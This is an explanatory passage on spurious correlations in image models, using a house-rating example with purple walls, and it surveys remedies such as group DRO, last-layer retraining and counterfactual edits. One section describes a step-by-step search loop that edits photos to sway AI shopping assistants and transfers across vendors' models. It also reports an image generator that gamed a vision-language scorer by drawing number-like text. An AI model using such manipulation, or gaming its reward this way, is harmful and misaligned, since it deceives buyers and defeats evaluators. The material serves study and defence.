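A seller who edits pictures only to attract buyers may still raise the house's ranking if the website scores the edited pictures. Tangermann quotes a property-data executive who warns that editing tools can remove power lines, add trees or replace grass with a pool. Anyone who uses the edited pictures as new training data will also be matching a house's sale price with an inaccurate picture of it.

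### Assistants that choose from photographs

Buyers may eventually let an AI assistant make the first selection. Sellers would then have a reason to edit their pictures to influence the assistant's model, even if the website doesn't use pictures in its ranking. Cherep and colleagues ran an experiment with edited pictures of houses, hotels, products and job candidates, and two of their results suggest that influencing a model this way would be fairly easy.

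The seller may not need access to the buyer's assistant. Only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the pictures while the editing program was improving them, but the finished pictures did well with models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Successful edits also work on new pictures. The researchers summarised what these edits had in common and gave the summary to the editing program as instructions. In three of the four tasks, this worked significantly better on new pictures than simply asking for a more appealing picture. Sellers could therefore reuse edits that another seller had already found to work.

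Some of the house edits went beyond lighting and tidying. The most successful search method added pools, fire pits and outdoor kitchens, and changed garage doors and cladding, although the program had instructions to preserve the house. An assistant that picks a house because of an invented pool is relying on false evidence, as a person would, rather than using a shortcut.

*Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) gives a more favourable account of such models. The researchers tested vision-language models on computer-generated pictures of shop shelves. A model's choice depended partly on where a product stood and which letter labelled it, so they varied position and label separately from the products and corrected for both. The corrected choices reflected stable preferences between products, and the models responded to prices as shoppers on a budget would.

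The two studies are compatible, because a model could have sensible preferences between products and still be influenced by a sunset in the photograph. Kim and colleagues varied products, positions, labels, viewpoints and prices, but a seller who edits a photograph changes its lighting and surroundings.

### When an image generator does the searching

A person who wants to game the house model has to discover the purple-wall rule and buy the paint. An image generator can do the equivalent automatically if its developers train it against a preference model. The generator produces pictures, the preference model scores them, and training adjusts the generator to produce more pictures like the high-scoring ones. The generator can change a wall as easily as a kitchen, so training can push it toward whichever feature has the largest weight.

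Suppose the score uses the two-cue weights and each training step changes a cue in proportion to its weight. The generator then increases purple four times as much as the visible condition of the kitchen. Each unit of purple also adds four times as much to the score, so purple accounts for 16/17, or 94%, of the rise. The pictures become very purple, but the kitchens in them look only a little better.

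Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) observed this kind of exploitation in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. In one experiment, they prompted an image generator for a certain number of animals and used a vision-language model to score the results. The generator learned to put writing in the picture that loosely resembled the requested number. These pictures scored highly even when the number of animals was wrong.

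Cherep and colleagues' search works on the same principle, although it changes the instructions for editing a picture and leaves the generator's weights alone. In their most successful method, two edited versions of a picture compete:

1. A judge model compares the two versions several times, seeing them in both orders, and the program discards any vote that changes with the order.
2. A language model uses the judge's comments to write several new sets of editing instructions for the losing version.
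3. The program makes a picture from each set, and the best of these replaces the loser.
4. The contest repeats until the votes are nearly even or the program reaches 30 rounds.

The researchers compared the results with those of a simpler method, which revises the instructions in response to written criticism but doesn't check whether each new picture beats the last. When comparing final pictures from the different methods, the nine models chose those from the competitive method 54% to 77% of the time and those from the simpler method 13% to 31%.

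People showed no such preference. They chose pictures from the competitive method 52% of the time and pictures from the simpler one 51% of the time. The study was too small to detect a slight preference, but it would almost certainly have detected one as large as most of the models showed. People did prefer edited pictures to the originals, so the editing program had found changes that made both people and models more likely to choose a picture. The extra gains from competition seem to have come mostly from features that influence models but not people.

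## What reduces the reliance, and at what cost?

A trainer who finds that the house model adds half a point for purple walls can start by rebalancing the data. In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 rated listings have purple walls, and 180 of those have high ratings, compared with about half of the other listings. Deleting 160 of the high-rated purple listings at random leaves 20 high-rated and 20 low-rated ones, so wall colour no longer predicts the rating.

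This removes only 1.6% of the data, but it leaves 40 purple-walled houses, so few that the model could still learn a chance pattern among them. Adding purple-walled houses with low ratings would be better but takes more work. In data from the same source, one purple-walled house in ten gets a low rating, so the trainer would need ratings for about 1,600 more to find 160 with low ratings. In a city where half of them get low ratings, 320 would be enough.

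Balancing the backgrounds in the training data can greatly improve worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained the same kind of network on three versions of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when the background matched the bird in every training picture, 73.8% when it matched in 95% of them, and 91.9% when it matched in half.

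A balanced dataset does not guarantee that a model will ignore a spurious feature. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab proved this for linear models with more features than training examples. Even if wall colour, for example, is independent of rating in the data, it may still correlate with a combination of other features that helps the model fit the ratings.

### Rating edited rooms

The trainer can find out whether the raters like purple by showing them the 200 edited photographs from the audit, with different raters seeing the white and purple versions of each house. If a single rating is typically off by 2 points, the difference between two ratings of the same house is typically off by 2.8. The average difference over 200 houses is typically off by only 0.2, so a half-point bonus for purple would probably show up. The trainer could then subtract half a point from the ratings of purple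 houses in the training data.

Hiding the cue from raters, as Hong and colleagues did with the colours of car wheels, prevents the bonus as long as the model trains on the same edited pictures.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so 20 exceptions among 10,000 listings hardly count. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the error of the worst group instead. Sagawa and colleagues, who built Waterbirds, developed a practical algorithm for it:

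1. Divide the training pictures into groups, such as low-rated houses with purple walls, and give every group the same weight.
2. Pick a group at random, draw a picture from it and calculate the model's loss on that picture.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η controls the speed, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model as in ordinary training, but multiply the size of the step by the group's weight.
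5. Repeat from step 2 with another group.

Suppose there are four groups, η is 0.1, and the loss is 2 for low-rated purple houses and 0.1 for the others. If the losses stay the same, ten draws from each group raise the weight of the low-rated purple houses from 25% to 69%. As the model's predictions for these houses improve, their loss falls and the other groups regain weight.

With standard settings, group DRO did little for large networks. They memorised the training pictures, so the loss was close to zero in every group, leaving almost nothing to correct. On the celebrity portraits, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO, but on Waterbirds it was 76.9% with group DRO and 60.0% with ordinary training.

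Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the networks from memorising. Ending training early raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0%. Penalising large weights 10,000 times more heavily than usual instead raised it to 84.6%, although the same penalty with ordinary training lowered it to 21.3%. Small groups still lost more accuracy than large ones between training and testing, so they added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 pictures and 0.03 for a group of 3,498. This adjustment and the heavy penalty together raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

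On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 97.0% accuracy on average and 63.7% in the worst group. Group DRO, after a wider search for good settings, reached 93.5% and 91.4%. Sampling equally from every group reached 95.1% and 88.0%, so balancing the groups, which is easier, achieved most of the improvement in the worst group.

Group DRO also has a weakness when labels are noisy. If raters disagree widely about purple houses, the loss for those houses will stay high no matter how well the model judges them. The algorithm will then keep giving them more weight, and less to houses from which the model could still learn.

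### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that networks learn to recognise the birds but give the background too much weight in their final layer. They tested this with images of birds on plain grey backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for the network trained on the usual data, and from 38.4% to 94% for the network trained without any birds on the wrong background.

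Their remedy leaves most of the network alone:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the features into scores, and freeze the others.
3. Assemble a small set of pictures with equally many from each group. The researchers kept all the pictures from the smallest group in their validation data and drew the same number from each of the others.
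4. Train a new last layer on this set, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with different random draws, ten times in all, and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, retraining one layer on a small balanced set raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The trainer has to label wall colour only in the balanced set, and fitting one layer takes minutes even with a very large dataset. With 20 low-rated purple houses, however, the balanced set would contain only 80 listings, which is few for a layer that may have thousands of features to weigh.

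Retraining the last layer can't recover information that the earlier layers have lost. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and that selecting features from all layers gave better results. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) found a more extreme case in networks trained from scratch on pictures of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts. Retraining the last layer on edited pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, while retraining the whole network gave 71.3%. The Waterbirds networks had an advantage because they were pretrained on ImageNet. Someone training a model on house ratings would have a similar advantage if they started with a pretrained network, provided that pretraining gave it features that detect cracked worktops.

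### Training on edited pictures

A trainer can also add counterfactual edits to the training data. If a house has a rating of 3, a copy with purple walls gets a 3 as well, so the model can no longer predict the rating from the paint. Alavi's version works as follows:

1. List possible edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply them, and use a second program to reject pictures in which the edit has damaged the object itself.
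3. Measure how much each edit changes the model's output, compared with irrelevant edits such as mirroring the picture.
4. Audit a sample of the accepted pictures, and drop any type of edit that too often changes what the label describes.
5. Retrain on edited pictures with their original labels, and penalise the model for giving different answers to a picture and its edited copy.
6. Repeat until no edit has more effect than the irrelevant ones.

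Alavi compared this method with others, using the same type of network throughout. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two planted shortcuts.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Celebrity portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 |
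| Last-layer retraining | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 |
| ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method without group labels | 85.6 | 88.5 | 82.4 |
| Exact edits | 94.0 | 94.1 | not possible |
| AI-generated edits | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 |

The exact edits worked best, but they were possible only because researchers had assembled these pictures from separate parts and could swap the backgrounds. House photographs aren't made this way, so the results for generated edits are a better guide to how the method would work on them. The image generator rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. On the portraits, the audit rejected the edit that mattered, and the method failed. The paper is a preprint, and AI assistants helped to develop its theory and experiments, so its figures need independent confirmation.

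Edits can greatly reduce accuracy if they change what the label describes. In one test, Alavi added a misleading watermark to bird pictures and trained a network on edits that changed only the background. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits also swapped in the wrong type of bird but kept the old label. The same could happen with houses if a generator asked to repaint a mouldy wall also removed the mould. The edited picture would keep its low rating, and the model would learn that mould makes no difference.

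### What does the trainer have to know?

All these remedies require the trainer to suspect wall colour, and most also need labels for it. Li and colleagues sort methods by the information they use about the incidental feature. Some need a label for it in every picture, some need to know only what kind of feature it is, some guess the labels, and general-purpose methods use no such information. Even methods that guess the labels usually need some real ones, because researchers use them to choose the settings, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out.

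No method can do entirely without such information, because the photographs and ratings alone don't show which correlations will last.

One way to guess which pictures are exceptions to the spurious correlation is to assume that they are the difficult ones. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* by training networks on subsets selected from ten datasets. They first trained a network on all the data and scored each picture by how far the network's answer was from the correct one. They then trained a new network on 40% of the pictures.

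| Pictures kept | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, celebrity portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 58.9 |
| Groups as equal as possible | 83.3 | 71.1 |
| Hardest | 74.6 | 38.3 |
| Easiest | 30.2 | 79.0 |

Keeping the hardest pictures helped on Waterbirds but hurt on the portraits, where keeping the easiest ones worked best. A trainer without labels for the incidental feature wouldn't know which to keep. On a collection of online comments, balanced subsets did worse than random ones (72.0% versus 77.4%). In very small subsets, choosing the hardest examples within each group gave results similar to or worse than choosing at random with the same balance. The hardest examples may include many with wrong labels.

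ShortcutProbe's good results without group labels don't extend to every dataset. On Spawrious, a set of dog pictures in which location correlates with breed, it scored 55.1% in one test, the same as ordinary training, while group DRO scored 80.1% and generated edits scored 73.2%.

Trainers can also mark the relevant parts of the picture. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained robot-control models to focus on the objects needed for a task in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*. In a simulation with distracting objects on the table, this raised one model's success rate at stacking blocks from 61% to 88%. Someone training a model to rate houses could use the same idea to make it ignore the sky and parked cars. It wouldn't help much with paint, because the model would still see the colour of any wall marked as relevant.

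### Why ignoring a feature can lower accuracy

In these experiments, accuracy on the worst group rose but average accuracy fell. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points with group DRO and by 3.9 with last-layer retraining. Part of the reason is that the incidental feature can contain information the intended ones lack. In the earlier example with two noisy cues, dropping purple tripled the error on houses from the same source.

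The Stanford researchers showed that accuracy can fall even when the intended features determine the label completely. We can adapt their example to houses. Suppose that, measured relative to the average house,

rating = 2 × kitchen + 2 × light + 2 × room size

purple = kitchen + 2 × light − 2 × room size

The training data contain one house, with a kitchen value of 1 and average light and room size. Its rating is therefore 2 and its purple value is 1. Many formulas fit this house, and we assume that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. If the formula cannot use purple, the result is 2 × kitchen, with a sum of 4. Allowing purple changes the result to kitchen + purple, with a sum of 2.

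Substituting the definition of purple turns the second formula into 2 × kitchen + 2 × light − 2 × room size. Its coefficient for light is correct, although the training data contain no information about light. If a new house has one more unit of light, the model with purple predicts its rating correctly, while the model without purple is 2 points too low. If a new house has one more unit of room size, the model with purple is 4 points too low, while the model without purple is only 2 points too low. Removing purple therefore makes predictions more accurate when houses vary mainly in room size, but less accurate when they vary mainly in light.

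The researchers found a similar trade-off in celebrity portraits. A small network predicted whether a person wore lipstick from the picture and a separate yes-or-no input for earrings. Removing the earrings input lowered overall accuracy by about 1 percentage point from 82%. Accuracy fell for people who wore both lipstick and earrings or neither, and rose for people who wore only one. Earrings were still visible in the pictures, so the experiment measured the effect of removing the extra input rather than all information about earrings.

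More varied training data would reduce this drawback, because the model would have to guess less. The researchers also proved that unlabelled data can help. In their linear setting, a trainer can use the model that uses purple to label new examples, then train a second model to reproduce those labels without relying on purple.

### When another shortcut takes over

Suppressing purple may also increase the effect of another shortcut, a problem Li and colleagues compare to Whac-A-Mole. In their UrbanCars pictures, a network has to tell city cars such as hatchbacks from country vehicles such as trucks. The background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both cues are wrong in only one training picture in 400. They report that even methods designed to combat shortcuts reduced reliance on one cue but increased it on another.

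They also found a shortcut in ImageNet that they had not planted. Many of its training pictures of cardboard boxes carry a Chinese watermark. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test picture, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on pictures with altered textures, which is meant to reduce reliance on texture, had mixed results. After this training, the watermark reduced overall accuracy by 17.3 percentage points instead of 26.7, but raised accuracy on boxes by 52 points instead of 40. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of boxes, so the 12-point difference amounts to six pictures.

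Alavi's bird pictures with watermarks give clearer evidence. Making the network ignore the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Making it ignore the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% in the first case and to 85.8% in the second, and it reached 98.2% when the network learned to ignore both.

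This can happen even if the model does not rely more heavily on the remaining shortcut. Suppose a good house gets +2 for its kitchen, +1.5 for purple walls and −3 for an amateur photograph. The total is +0.5, so the model calls the house good. Without the bonus for purple walls, the total is −1 and the model wrongly calls the house bad, even though the penalty for amateur photographs hasn't changed.

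Removing one cue can also produce a real increase in the model's reliance on another. If we add the quality of the photography to the two-cue example, with noise of variance 0.5, the best weights are 0.125 on the kitchen, 0.5 on purple and 0.25 on photography. If the trainer removes purple and retrains, the weight on photography doubles to 0.5. The weight on the kitchen also doubles, to 0.25, so photography still counts twice as much as the kitchen.

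A test for purple alone would miss this, so the trainer should repeat the whole set of edits after each remedy. Even then, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that a model that avoids the known shortcuts may be using unknown ones. How shortcuts interact is also poorly understood. *MiMu (2025)* presents a method for handling several shortcuts at once, but it leaves this question to future work and aims to reduce reliance on shortcuts, not eliminate it.

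### Sellers who adapt

Waterbirds tests a model on a fixed set of pictures, but a seller can keep looking for changes that still raise the score. Group DRO prepares a model for changes in how common each training group is, such as an increase in low-rated houses with purple walls. A seller can also paint the ceiling and doors purple, or switch to another feature. The platform therefore needs defences that don't depend on predicting what sellers will change next.

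One way to reduce reliance on spurious features is to use features that are expensive to fake. Suppose an extra point is worth £1,000 to a seller and painting the house costs £200. Painting is then worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than 0.2 points. Editing the photo to make the house look painted is almost free, so even a tiny bonus would encourage it. Floor area from official records or a surveyor's report on the roof is much harder to fake, but somebody has to collect that information.

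Inspecting a random sample of listings can catch digitally altered photographs. If altering a photograph earns a seller £500 and the platform inspects 2% of listings, the penalty has to exceed £25,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If it inspects 10%, the penalty has to exceed £5,000. Removing the listing may be a more realistic penalty than a fine. A seller who actually paints the house purple would pass a check for altered photographs, but inspectors can also rate the house in person. Those ratings would show whether high-scoring houses are better, and would make better training labels than ratings of photographs.

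Limiting feedback makes it harder to find tricks by trial and error. The platform could show a new score only once a week, so a seller can't test 30 edited versions of a photo in an afternoon. Rounding scores to whole numbers would help less, because an estate agency could still detect a half-point bonus by averaging many scores. Both measures would also make the feedback less useful to honest sellers.

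The platform can also watch for features that suddenly become more common. If 2% of listings normally have purple walls, 1,000 new listings should contain about 20, give or take 4 or 5. Forty would be a clear warning. To check whether purple has simply become popular, the platform should compare its listings with homes advertised where the score has no influence. Such monitoring works best for features somebody has thought to count, though a program could also look for unusual changes in the numbers an image encoder produces.

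### Rules for valuations and photographs

Some US lenders now have a legal duty to guard against manipulation. Six federal agencies adopted quality-control standards for automated valuation models, and FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) gives 7 August 2024 as the publication date and 1 October 2025 as the date the rule took effect. RegReport's *Agencies jointly issue final automated valuation rule setting quality control standards* (2024) lists five requirements:

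- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
- protect against the manipulation of data
- seek to avoid conflicts of interest
- require random sample testing and reviews
- comply with nondiscrimination laws

The rule covers fewer models than its title suggests. According to Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025), it applies to models used by mortgage lenders, and by firms that package mortgages into securities, to value a consumer's main home as collateral for a loan. This includes business loans secured by such a home, according to Bunting and Brown's *Final AVM Rule Affects Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Issuers*. A website that only ranks listings falls outside this definition.

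Lenders covered by the rule must maintain policies and control systems, but the five requirements don't prescribe a particular test for shortcuts. Repainting walls in a sample of photographs could help a lender check how easily sellers can manipulate its model. Removing expensive cars from the photographs could help with the nondiscrimination requirement by showing whether the model infers wealth from them.

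Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 723 has required estate agents who advertise a home for sale with digitally altered pictures to disclose the changes and give buyers access to the originals. The law covers changes to walls and furniture, but not routine adjustments such as cropping or exposure. The disclosure can warn a buyer that a purple wall is really white, but a ranking model that gives higher scores to purple walls will still do so unless the website scores the original picture.
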